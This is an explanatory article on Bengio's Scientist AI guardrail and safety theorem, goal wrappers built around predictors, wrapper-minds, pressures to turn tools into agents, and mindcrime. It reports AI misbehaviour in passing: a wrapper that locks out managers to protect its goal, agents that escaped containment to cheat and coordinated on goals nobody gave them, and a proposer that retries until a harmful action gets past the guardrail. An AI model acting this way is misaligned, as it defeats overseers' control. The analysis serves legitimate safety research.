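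In the 2026 work's definition of the corresponding error, with a tolerance of 10%, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training. The proof assumes that the Predictor approaches the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face, so it mostly restates that assumption in a useful form. It also doesn't address what the words in the question have come to mean.

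The Explainer's statements can expose a goal that the system can describe, but some of its knowledge may never be put into words. The network might contain a hidden search that produces sensible explanations and still biases a few important answers. Bengio and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that causing serious harm this way would take many coordinated errors, which training is very unlikely to produce by chance. Their safety theorem makes this claim precise.

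### Learning causes without acting

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about an earlier description of the project, argues that a system can't learn cause and effect if it never acts. Suppose records show that patients who take the lung drug live longer. The drug may help them, or doctors may prefer to give it to healthier patients. More records of the same kind won't show which explanation is right, but an AI that could run a trial might find out. The post concludes that Scientist AI will always be behind systems that are free to explore.

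A commenter replied that some simple assumptions help a lot: causes generally come before their effects, and people are usually right when they describe one thing as causing another. The post's writer answered that a system relying on such descriptions would only index existing knowledge and wouldn't be a scientist.

Correlations alone can't identify causes, as the objection says, but the learner doesn't have to run experiments itself. If researchers assigned the drug to patients at random, their measurements can separate the drug's effect from the doctors' preferences, and a system that reads the results can use them as well as one that ran the trial. Bengio and colleagues include medical observations among their factual records, and their causal models don't allow later events to cause earlier ones. They also note that some causal models will still be impossible to tell apart.

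The disadvantage is greatest for questions that nobody has investigated, because the Predictor can only average over the rival explanations. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold or human researchers to collect more information, which can inform the Predictor's answers. However, something other than the Predictor has to decide which experiments to run.

### What existed by late 2026

The 2026 safety argument is theoretical and reports no experiments with a trained Predictor. It leaves three things for future work: a working contextualisation algorithm, an efficient way to approximate the posterior, and tests of how the system interprets factual statements. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said the work was under way and that they planned to evaluate each component in turn.

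Funding has grown faster than the published evidence. LawZero started with $30 million and over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then seek the resources to train a system as large as the leading AI models, because he thought a guardrail had to be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components at scale. The Canadian and German governments have committed a further C$300 million, partly for more researchers and computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in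 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

Early demonstrations may not test the design on which the safety argument depends. In that design, the Predictor is trained from random settings on contextualised data alone, which would be expensive at the scale of current models. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments could instead start with an existing language model and train it further with the new objective. Such experiments could show whether the method makes a model more accurate or less likely to flatter its users, but the model would start with whatever habits it had acquired from imitating people.

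## What does the Scientist AI safety theorem prove?

The safety theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training a Predictor from random settings will produce one whose answers help cause serious harm despite a guardrail. The proof is a few lines long, but that limit depends on two numbers that nobody yet knows how to calculate.

### Harm and the guardrail

The designers first describe a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. Bengio's team's example is an AI system escaping human oversight, perhaps by copying itself to an outside server. Choosing H is a value judgement. Bengio told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that it was essentially impossible to write a mathematical formula for harms that involve people and society. The design doesn't need a formula, because if the description of H is ambiguous, the Predictor should spread its probability over the possible readings, so a dangerous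 reading will raise its estimate of harm.

Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail asks the Predictor how likely H is if the answer goes out, and how likely it is if the system says nothing. It compares the two in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The guardrail withholds the answer when

(log-odds of H if the answer goes out) − (log-odds of H if the system says nothing) ≥ α

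where α is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose H has a 1 in 10,000 chance if the system says nothing. An answer that makes it 2 in 10,000 raises the log-odds by 0.69, and an answer that makes it 1.01 in 10,000 raises them by 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail would release only the answer with the smaller effect.

This rule treats silence as the safe choice. That is reasonable for a question about making explosives, but not for a doctor's question during an emergency. Bengio's team says cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

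### What makes a predictor dangerous

The guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates, so it can let harmful answers through if the Predictor underestimates harm. The definition of a dangerous predictor therefore uses the estimates of the ideal posterior that training aims at. A predictor is dangerous if, by the posterior's estimate, running it behind its guardrail for as long as the system is in use raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A, compared with a system that never answers. The limit A applies to the combined effect of all the answers, whereas the threshold α applies to a single answer.

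This definition doesn't refer to goals, so the theorem can't show that a trained Predictor has none. Errors that happen to add up to enough harm make a predictor dangerous even if it has no goals, and a hidden goal doesn't make it dangerous unless the goal makes H much more likely. Bengio's team connects goals to danger by arguing that intention can be recognised from behaviour, because a system with a goal reliably brings about something that would almost never happen by accident. If such behaviour is very unlikely, so are hidden goals that would cause serious harm, but harmless hidden goals could still exist.

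### The theorem and its proof

Most networks with random settings predict badly, so we would learn little from comparing a trained predictor with all of them. Bengio's team groups predictors by loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior's. A loss band contains all predictors whose loss falls in a narrow range, such as 0.30 to 0.31.

Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the settings are random. Let C be a number large enough that training never multiplies the dangerous share of any band by more than C. Theorem 5.26 then states that, at every step of training,

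chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The table shows why, using invented figures for three bands.

| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Highest possible share after training | Chance that the trained predictor is in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 10% |
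| Middle | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 20% |
| Low | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 5 million | 70% |

The overall chance of a dangerous predictor is the average of the shares after training, weighted by the last column. Here it is at most about 1 in 2.9 million. Every share in the average is at most C × R, or one in a million, so the average is too. That completes the proof, given the technical condition that training can't produce a kind of predictor that had no chance of arising from the random settings.

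If C is a billion, C × R equals 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee. With a finite number of bands, some C always exists, because a share can't rise above 100%. Assuming that C exists therefore tells us almost nothing. The guarantee is useful only if C is much smaller than 1/R.

Bengio's team also offers a simpler result that doesn't involve C, for readers who doubt that C is small. If enough training brings the Predictor as close as desired to the posterior, and the guardrail works well when it uses the posterior itself, then the system becomes safe in the limit. But real training stops before the limit, and the main theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that developers would have.

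### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that pursuing a goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which a random network is unlikely to make by chance. Bengio illustrated this with the game of Go in the 2025 talk. If 1 in 100 available moves is good enough at each turn, and a player needs about 100 such moves to win, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

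The 2026 argument applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Let H be severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. For H to occur, the chatbot would have to make each user more vulnerable over a long series of conversations, and the guardrail would have to approve its replies. Suppose this takes 100 mistaken approvals per user, or 10,000 in all. If each mistake is made by 1% of the predictors in a loss band, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

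A more detailed version of the theorem replaces independence with a geometric argument. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. Suppose there are a million questions, and 1,000 of them are critical to a harmful plan. If the direction is random, the critical questions receive 0.1% of the total squared error on average. Suppose the predictor is dangerous only if those questions receive at least 1%. By the formula that Bengio's team gives for this case, the chance that the predictor is dangerous is below 10⁻³⁰⁵⁴.

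Other factors make dangerous predictors more common. The full limit on their share of a band is

exp(K + S + ln N − G)

where G measures the rarity that comes from geometry, N is the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm, S allows for random settings that favour such patterns, and K allows for training that favours them. Bengio's team expects K and ln N to grow with the number of critical questions, which is far smaller than the total number of questions. In the example, G is about 7,033. If K and ln N were each 1,000 and S were zero, the share would still be below 10⁻²¹⁸⁵. Training could therefore make dangerous predictors enormously more common without making them likely, provided they were rare enough to begin with.

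### Why training might not favour them

Consequence-invariant training does not reward a predictor for what its released answers cause, so it does not directly favour predictors that would help to bring about H. It can still favour them by accident, because it depends on quantities such as the size of the gradient (the direction and strength of the next adjustment) and how sharply the loss curves. If one of these happens to be closely associated with danger, C will be large. Bengio's team considers this unlikely because the training program would in effect have to contain a good detector of dangerous predictors that nobody had put there.

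This is a plausibility argument, since nobody has measured C for any network. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that properties of the training method, such as adding random noise, would help secure the guarantees. The written argument that followed in July is more cautious, mentioning noise as a possible way to reduce C and leaving its effect to future theory and experiments.

In the same interview, Bengio said the protection covers anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck. The theorem supports this description only if C is small enough. A random network can't play Go well, but training can produce one that makes 100 good moves in a row, because the score rewards winning. The argument for Scientist AI depends on training having no comparable reward for causing harm and nothing else with a similar effect.

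### One feature that causes every error

A neural network's errors are seldom independent. Suppose one internal feature makes a predictor rate any warmly worded reply as harmless. The chatbot always uses a warm tone as it flatters lonely users and gradually encourages them to give up their friends and medication, so a predictor with this feature may approve all 10,000 replies. If that happens for 1% of the predictors in a band, R is at least 1%, however many approvals the harm requires. A C of 100 would then be enough to remove the guarantee.

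A network with random settings is unlikely to have such a feature, because recognising a warm tone takes training. This helps keep R small, but training could make C large, because it builds features that improve many predictions at once, and "warm replies are harmless" is correct most of the time. The errors could then appear together as a side effect of ordinary learning, without any reward for harm or an inner optimiser.

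Bengio's team doesn't assume in the theorem that errors are independent, and calls the 1% figure purely illustrative. R is the actual share of dangerous predictors, including those whose errors have a common cause. The team argues that training would penalise systematic errors. The design requires training to give questions about harm at least a minimum weight. The design also penalises inconsistency, so a predictor would lose accuracy if it judged a reply harmless while predicting that the reply would lead the user to stop taking essential medication. A feature that causes many errors matters to the theorem only if those errors combine to make H more likely.

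These points give some reason to expect training to correct the feature, but they don't show how often it will. Suppose questions about harm make up 5% of training, and the feature gives the wrong answer to 1 in 1,000 of them. It causes an error on only one training question in 20,000, and its benefits elsewhere could easily outweigh the penalty. Bengio's team acknowledges that the geometric argument has a related weakness, since harmful errors could be much more common than estimated if they lie in directions where a network can change a great deal with little effect on its loss.

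The guardrail's formula can produce a shared error even more simply. A barely trained predictor might answer 50% to every question. It would give H the same probability whether or not the chatbot sent a reply, so the guardrail would calculate no increase in harm and approve every reply. If the chatbot were harmful, nearly every predictor in the earliest loss band could be dangerous, and R would be close to 1.

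Bengio's team suggests that starting networks with estimates near 50% makes dangerous errors less likely, because such networks don't assign very low probabilities to harm. That is true for a guardrail that blocks any reply with an estimated risk above, say, 1%, but not for one that uses only the difference between two estimates. Developers could use both rules and avoid releasing barely trained networks. The more detailed theorem would also let them consider only the bands that training has reached, instead of the worst band anywhere.

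### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The safety argument assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if it used the ideal posterior. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. Suppose the threshold α is 0.01, and the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.005. All of them pass the guardrail. If their effects add up, the log-odds rise by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and raises a risk of 0.01% to about 1.5%. Designers could instead limit the total rise in log-odds and divide that limit among the answers. If the limit were 0.5, divided equally, each of the 1,000 answers could raise the log-odds by at most 0.0005. Bengio's team leaves the details of such a scheme to later work.

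If misleading records cause the posterior to underestimate a drug's side effects, a predictor that matches the posterior will count as safe even if its answers lead doctors to prescribe the drug. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the theorem, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and says the theorem doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes.

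Because the theorem relies on the posterior, it also does not rule out Christiano's worry that a leading hypothesis could contain agents who manipulate its predictions. Bengio's team replies that the posterior can model malicious agents without being one. If it gave such agents a high probability, it would also predict the harm they intend, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply works if the hypothesis predicts the agents' behaviour accurately. In Christiano's scenario, however, the agents control the hypothesis's predictions, possibly including those about harm. A predictor that copied those predictions would match the posterior, so the theorem would not count it as dangerous. The assumption that the guardrail is adequate has to exclude this case.

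Several other risks are outside the theorem's scope:

- People could misuse the system. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee concerns what the AI does of its own accord, and that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail.
- Several predictors could interact. Each of two systems might keep its effect on H below the limit while their combined effect exceeds it. The proof considers only one predictor.
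- Developers could build agents on top of the Predictor. A separately trained agent might learn which harmful actions the guardrail mistakenly approves and search for more of them. The guardrail's errors would then no longer have to line up by chance.
- Attackers could tamper with the training data or write questions designed to cause errors. Bengio's team expects contextualisation to give some protection, because the Predictor treats an instruction in a document as something that somebody wrote. The theorem doesn't measure that protection.

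*AI Safety* (2026) discusses Scientist AI as part of a wider system of safeguards and proposes adding independent verification and operational controls. Rob Wiblin reports in his summary of the 80,000 Hours interview he conducted that critics doubt Scientist AI would be as technically solid in practice as in theory.

### How the theorem's assumptions could fail a test

Bengio's team proposes a way to refute the claim that R is small. Researchers would separately train many networks with different random settings and record each network's loss before and after training. They would then choose narrow loss bands, especially those in which training tends to finish, and search them for dangerous predictors. Finding many in one band would be strong evidence that R is not small.

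Finding no dangerous predictors would be much weaker evidence. If researchers examined 3,000 randomly chosen predictors from a band and none were dangerous, they could be about 95% confident that the dangerous share was below 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident that it was below one in a billion, they would have to examine about three billion and find none. Bengio's team accepts that such tests can refute a small R but can't establish one without a further argument about the structure of the networks.

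It is also hard to sample the right predictors. R refers to networks with random settings, and almost none of these have a low loss. Researchers could train networks to reach the low bands, but training might change the share that are dangerous. Bengio's team suggests adapting methods from statistical physics that estimate how many arrangements of a system have a given energy, with loss in place of energy. Training with controlled noise could also help researchers explore a band.

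A separate experiment could look for signs that C is large by comparing predictors with nearly equal losses and checking whether their gradients, or other quantities that affect training, are associated with underestimating harm. A strong association would suggest that training could favour dangerous predictors by accident.

These experiments also need a substitute for the ideal posterior. Researchers could use an artificial world small enough for a program to compute the correct probabilities. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch. Researchers could check whether those models make the same mistake about harm across many conversations, as a predictor that trusts warm replies would.

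## What happens when a goal is wrapped around a predictor?

The Scientist AI safety theorem doesn't cover agents that developers build on top of the Predictor, and a simple one takes very little work to build. Suppose a hospital has an accurate, disinterested predictor and wants shorter waits in its emergency department. A programmer writes a short program with four steps:

1. List the actions the hospital could take.
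2. For each action, ask the predictor how likely it is that the average recorded wait next month will be under two hours.
3. Rank the actions by that probability.
4. Carry out the one at the top.

This program is a goal wrapper, an outer structure that holds a goal and uses a predictor to find actions that serve that goal. The predictor still only answers questions, and its settings haven't changed. But the hospital's system as a whole now selects actions for the outcomes they lead to, which makes it an agent. Without the fourth step, it would be a tool like Karnofsky's route planner, which displays the best option and lets the user decide what to do.

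### Correct answers and bad choices

Suppose the predictor gives the following answers, all of them accurate.

| Action | Chance that the recorded wait is under two hours |
|---|---|
| Hire two more nurses | 55% |
| Open a clinic for minor injuries | 70% |
| Start the clock only when a nurse first sees the patient | 97% |

The wrapper changes the clock, and patients wait as long as before. The programmer could fix this by asking about actual waits instead of recorded ones. But suppose the 70% predicted for the clinic allows for the chance that managers will cancel it to save money, and the list also includes opening the clinic and locking the managers out of the system that controls it. If locking them out raises the chance of success to 78%, the wrapper does it. Omohundro expected a chess-playing robot to protect itself in this way. Here the predictor has no stake in the result, but the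 wrapper behaves the same way because the list happens to include the option and the ranking doesn't penalise it.

Realistic plans have many steps. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. That is far too many to list, so something has to propose the promising ones. In the comments on nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), a LessWrong member called lc gave this job to an oracle. lc's short program repeatedly queries the oracle for the computer instruction that would produce the most paperclips, and runs it. Quintin Pope, another commenter, agreed that this would work with an oracle that already knew how to pursue any goal, but doubted that developers could easily train one without giving it goals, since a system that has learned to pursue many different goals probably has many goals of its own.

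Pope's objection is stronger against a system that has learned to find plans than against one that only estimates the outcome of a given plan. This is a reason to separate the two tasks, as LawZero does with Scientist AI's Explainer and Predictor.

### How a search finds the predictor's mistakes

Real predictors make errors, and a search for the highest score tends to favour plans that the predictor overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, each with a true value of zero. The predictor's errors are random and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of its estimates are within 1 of the truth. The errors average about zero across all the plans, but the wrapper takes the plan with the highest estimate, which will be about 3.2 on average. That plan is no better than the other 999 and ranks first only because the predictor overestimated it the most.

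| Number of plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The overestimate grows slowly because errors of this kind are seldom very large. Occasional gross errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful but the predictor rates it at 10. A wrapper that compares ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares 10,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it. A predictor that is roughly right about 99.9% of plans can therefore still lead a wrapper that compares many plans to choose a harmful one nearly every time.

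Searching does help when some plans are better than others. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best out of 1,000 has an estimate of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3, so the wrapper finds a good plan but overestimates its value by a factor of about two.

An ideal posterior would already allow for this. It would halve every estimate in the last example and rate all the plans in the first example the same. The overestimates come from the gap between the trained network and the posterior. More training should narrow that gap, but a wide search will favour plans where it is still large.

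Designers can also make the search less aggressive. If the wrapper picks at random from the 100 highest-rated plans out of 1,000, the average overestimate falls from 3.2 to about 1.75. The wrapper then has a 1% chance of picking a single plan with a gross error, instead of being nearly certain to pick it. But when the estimates are good, the wrapper will usually miss the best plan.

### Minds with a fixed goal at the top

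nostalgebraist uses the name "wrapper-mind" for an AI that has this arrangement inside it. An earlier post, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, describes the structure. A single goal sits at the top and decides which of the system's abilities to use and when. Each ability may involve a powerful search of its own. A wrapper-mind that wants paperclips might play excellent chess, for example, but its skill would come from a chess routine, because the goal of making paperclips doesn't tell anyone how to win at chess. Control runs in one direction only, so nothing the abilities discover can change the goal.

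nostalgebraist asks why so many writers on AI risk assume that a very capable system must have this shape. People don't seem to. Their goals change over the years, often with their approval, and their abilities work well without a fixed goal in charge. The answer matters because a system more like a person might be unsure about its values and open to persuasion. A wrapper-mind would tend to push the world to extremes that suit its own goal exactly and almost any other goal badly. If the hospital's wrapper cared only about waiting times, for instance, it might turn most patients away.

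Some commenters thought this contrast was too sharp. Donald Hobson argued that someone who wants three things may still benefit quite a lot from a system that pursues only two of them. Changeable goals aren't necessarily safer. Hobson imagined a paperclip maximiser that switches to making staples if it ever sees a walrus wearing a hat. Vladimir Nesov expected that even systems that aren't wrapper-minds would eventually build them, because wrapper-minds are the most efficient way to achieve a goal.

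Thane Ruthenis argues in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* that training pushes systems towards this structure. Learned habits can work well in familiar situations, but each serves the training objective only approximately, so if training covers enough different environments, every habit will fail in at least one of them. Ruthenis concludes that only a system that explicitly aims at the objective will do well everywhere. In environments with few resources, any other goal is a distraction and any missed chance to gather resources lowers the score, so training should also remove other goals and strengthen the drive to gather resources. Ruthenis claims only that training moves systems in this direction, and allows that it may stop partway, as evolution did with humans.

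A critic replied that a system with a completely different goal could score just as well once it had worked out what training rewards. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but few people make that their only aim. Ruthenis then reframed the argument, saying that in a varied enough world no memory can hold all the habits a system needs, so the system must contain a part that invents new ones. Ruthenis expected training to direct that part at the objective. The critic answered that a system could use such a part when needed, like any other skill, without putting it in charge. By then Ruthenis was unsure whether this part would be a fixed wrapper.

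The argument is most persuasive for systems that learn by acting in many environments. A predictor fitted to a fixed set of records can't gather resources during training, so the part of the argument about why one goal would crowd out everything else doesn't apply to it.

When a programmer wraps a goal around a predictor, the resulting system has a goal regardless of what training favours. People can read and change that goal in the code, which is much easier than finding a goal inside a neural network. This is an advantage only as long as the system can't stop them from changing it.

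### Four ways to place the goal elsewhere

One way to use a predictor is to put a fixed goal in an outer program. Other arrangements put the goal elsewhere and have different weaknesses.

| Arrangement | Who holds the goal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person chooses among forecasts | That person | People stop checking, or the forecasts leave out a drawback |
| The wrapper can only veto | Whoever proposes the actions; the wrapper holds only a limit on harm | The proposer keeps trying until a harmful action passes |
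| The wrapper does what a person would approve | That person, through a prediction of their judgement | The search favours plans with faults the person would miss |
| A user sets a new goal for each task | The user, until the task ends | The agent does harm during the task or leaves something behind |

If a person chooses which plan to follow, the system is closest to Karnofsky's tool. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* warns that the person may still miss a plan's flaws, because a summary may omit the main drawback or describe the plan as favourably as possible. People also check less as they come to trust a system. And if the predictor has already narrowed 1,000 plans to five, those five will tend to be ones it overrates.

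A tool can also do harm if it chooses its wording for the effect on the reader. In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant imagined a tool that looks for a cure for a disease and scores each possible report by how the reader will react. It picks a report so horrifying that the patient commits suicide, because that eliminates the disease at no cost. Another participant replied that a proper tool would choose its answer and its presentation separately.

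A wrapper that can only veto, such as the Scientist AI guardrail, can block actions but never initiates them. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that even this is a kind of agency, because the guardrail makes decisions, but its only aim is to avoid dangerous actions. The system that proposes the actions has the larger goal, and the main danger is that it will search for the guardrail's mistakes.

In the mental-health example, serious harm was almost impossible because it required 10,000 independent mistaken approvals, each with a 1% chance. Now suppose the chatbot can reword rejected replies, and each new wording of a harmful reply has its own 1% chance of approval. With up to 1,000 attempts per reply, the chatbot has a 65% chance of getting all 10,000 approvals. With only three attempts, the chance is again negligible. A veto therefore protects much better if the designers limit retries or treat repeated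 rejections as a warning.

Bengio and colleagues say that the agent should also have a cautious default action or policy to use after a rejection. For example, if the guardrail stops a self-driving car from changing lanes, the car is still moving and needs a safe alternative.

The third arrangement replaces the hospital's written goal with a prediction of whether its director would approve of a plan. If the wrapper goes by what she will think after the plan is carried out, it will favour plans that prevent complaints from reaching her. If it goes by what she would say now, after reading a full description of the plan, hiding complaints should score badly. But a search through thousands of plans will still favour those with faults she wouldn't notice, even if the predictor is right about her verdict.

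Setting a new goal for each task limits how far ahead the system has reason to plan. If the hospital asks for next week's staff rota and the goal lapses on Friday, the wrapper gains nothing from resources that would only become useful next year. It can still do harm before Friday, and accounts it opens may stay open and programs it starts may keep running after the goal lapses. This protection weakens as users set longer tasks.

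Current agents often receive their goals in this way. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes them as a fixed language model connected to a computer by software called a harness. The paper calls an agent unsafe if it would ever send a request to run a program from a forbidden set, and argues that nobody can verify in general that an agent is safe. A harness could still refuse each forbidden request, provided the designers knew which programs to forbid.

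### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people probably won't keep using tools when they could have agents. Drivers want to reach their destination more than they want good directions, and investors want profits more than good advice. Keeping a person in charge of each decision also slows the system down. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed.

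This pressure grows as predictors improve. Suppose a predictor takes ten minutes to reach a decision and a person takes another ten to check it. Removing the person doubles the speed. If the predictor takes only ten seconds and the check still takes ten minutes, removing the person makes the process 61 times as fast.

The person may also end up making the results worse. Gwern's essay describes "advanced chess", in which people played with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

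Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can match any tool by only answering questions, so with enough experience to learn when to act, it should never do worse. It can do better when actions help, for example by choosing which data to collect or which experiment to run. This shows that agency can improve prediction, but not that the improvement is always worth the extra risk or that the predictor itself has to take the actions.

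A tool might even recommend that it be given more control. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan for a goal makes the best use of everything its owner has, including the AI itself. If a hospital asks how to cut waiting times, an honest predictor might give the highest chance of success to a plan in which the predictor runs the emergency department, even if it has no goal of doing so. The hospital still has to decide whether to follow the plan, and it could ask for plans that don't put the predictor in charge.

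AI companies now build agents for much the same reasons Gwern gave. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that users want agents and that building them makes business sense. Bengio called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible", according to Fortune (2026). His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them.

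Predictors remain useful despite the demand for agents. Gwern's point about speed applies to human checkers, but a predictor can check proposals as fast as another program makes them. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch and the Predictor forecasts its likely effects. Agents may also come to rely on predictors for most of their knowledge. The part that pursues goals could then be a fairly small program around a large model that has no goals.

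The main drawback of using a predictor as a guardrail is the computing power it needs. Rob Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the cost of training, and Bengio agreed. Bengio also thought that a guardrail might need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm, though it would still have to be as smart as the agent. Some companies use a copy of the agent as its own monitor, but it is unclear why they trust the copy. Wiblin thought a predictor trained in a very different way would at least provide an independent judgment.

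### An agent built on Scientist AI

Bengio wants to use the Predictor to build safe agents as well as guardrails. His *Introducing LawZero* already included this aim, and in the April 2026 interview he explained how it might work. The system would use the Predictor to estimate how likely a proposed action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and would choose actions based on those estimates. Suppose one plan for the emergency department has a 90% chance of success and a 60% chance of being safe, and another has chances of 75% and 99%. If success and safety are independent, the first plan achieves both 54% of the time and the second 74%, so the system would choose the second.

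The agent would learn which actions work from records of what people and other AI systems did and what followed. Bengio contrasts this with reinforcement learning, which he thinks leads systems to develop goals that nobody chose. The agent could also choose experiments, which the Predictor can't do by itself. It would estimate how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty, and the guardrail would rule out the harmful ones. For example, it could recommend launching a balloon to help decide between the two rival storm models.

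Combining the two goals in one question doesn't stop the search from favouring errors, because a plan can still come out on top if the Predictor overrates its safety. Bengio acknowledges the danger of training the policy (the part that chooses actions) separately from the guardrail, and proposes two defences:

- The network would estimate how far to trust each of its answers, and the system would reject a proposal when the answer about harm was too uncertain. For example, it might reject a plan with a 2% estimated risk if the true figure could plausibly be 20%, and accept one with a 3% risk if the figure was unlikely to exceed 4%.
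- The same network would act as both policy and guardrail by answering different questions. Developers would train the two together so that the policy didn't optimise too hard where the guardrail was unreliable.

The first defence works when the network has low confidence in its mistaken predictions, but it would miss a confident mistake. The second should help a great deal because it removes the separately trained opponent. The selection effect remains, since comparing 1,000 plans favours the overrated ones even if no part of the system has learned to find them. A shared network may also make related errors about success and harm. If it wrongly predicts that patients in a certain group recover quickly, it will both overrate a plan to send them home early and underrate the danger.

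Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the Predictor and the agent would each have an "exponentially small probability" of achieving a challenging and harmful goal. Wiblin's summary says Bengio believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. This claim about agents went further than the theorem Bengio and colleagues published in July. When they published it, they listed safety arguments for such agents as future work, and LawZero described agents as a subject of its current research.

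Extending the proof to an agent won't be straightforward. The argument for the Predictor relies on training having no signal that favours particular outcomes, but an agent's policy has to favour some outcomes to be useful. A proof for the agent would need to show that choosing actions for their results doesn't also lead the policy towards the guardrail's mistakes, even over long series of actions.

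Bengio expects a competitive agent to need about as much computing power as the leading models, which LawZero can't afford by itself. Wiblin mentions critics who think it may arrive too late to matter. In November 2026, Be Giant still described the project as a guardrail for other systems.

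## Could a predictor create sentient beings, and how might that be prevented?

A predictor might do harm while it is still working out an answer, whereas a goal wrapper does harm through the actions it takes. *Computation Hazards* (2012), a LessWrong post that summarises risks of this kind, describes someone asking a predictor what an engineer will do if they give him a contract. The predictor could base its answer on his past jobs and the size of the fee, or it could model his mind closely enough to follow his thinking as he decides, including his worries about the deadline. A model that detailed might be sentient, meaning that it has experiences of its own, such as pleasure or pain, and it would exist only until the predictor had its answer.

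A predictor wouldn't need a goal to create sentient beings. Training for accuracy favours whichever model predicts best, regardless of what that model might feel. Scientist AI's safeguards, consequence-invariance and the guardrail, don't address this problem because they concern the effects of releasing an answer, and any suffering by the model would occur while the system was still calculating one.

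### How a model of a person might become a person

Yudkowsky uses the history of astronomy in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) to illustrate how more accurate models can resemble their subject more closely. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with systems of circles that looked little like the real solar system. Later ones followed simplified planets from moment to moment under the law of gravity, and their models were accurate enough to let them deduce the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the path of Uranus. Yudkowsky makes the same point about aircraft in *Mindcrime*. A rough model needs only the shape, mass and engine power, but one good enough for engineers has to simulate the air flowing over the wings.

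An accurate model of a person has to predict what the person says, including what they say about their own experience. If someone asked a detailed model of Eliezer Yudkowsky whether it was conscious, it would answer that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have experiences, for much the same reason that he does. Yudkowsky concludes that the model may be a person, though not necessarily the same person it represents. The argument depends on what causes the answer, so it doesn't apply to a program that merely prints the words "I am conscious".

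Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently powerful mind would probably create a sentient being if it tried to model a human as accurately as possible and had nothing against creating one. Even a fairly early AI system could do so by accident, because minds simpler than a human's may be capable of sentience.

A predictor could create an enormous number of sentient beings because it may test many hypotheses about each person. To predict what the engineer will do, it might try a million versions of him that differ in how much he needs the money or dislikes the client, and discard those that don't fit his past behaviour. If these versions are people, discarding them ends their lives. Even if each lasted only one second, a trillion of them would have about 31,700 years of experience between them. Nick Bostrom calls moral harm inside an AI's own computations "mindcrime".

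### A test that only has to recognise what isn't a person

Yudkowsky proposed a safeguard called a nonperson predicate, a test that must return 1 for any computation that is a person and may return 0 or 1 for any that is not. A 0 therefore means the computation is definitely not a person, while a 1 means it might be one. The predictor may run a model only if the test returns 0.

| | Test returns 0, so the predictor runs the model | Test returns 1, so the predictor doesn't run it |
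|---|---|---|
| The model is a person | The predictor has created a person | The test has prevented this |
| The model isn't a person | The predictor can safely use the model | The predictor loses a harmless model and perhaps some accuracy |

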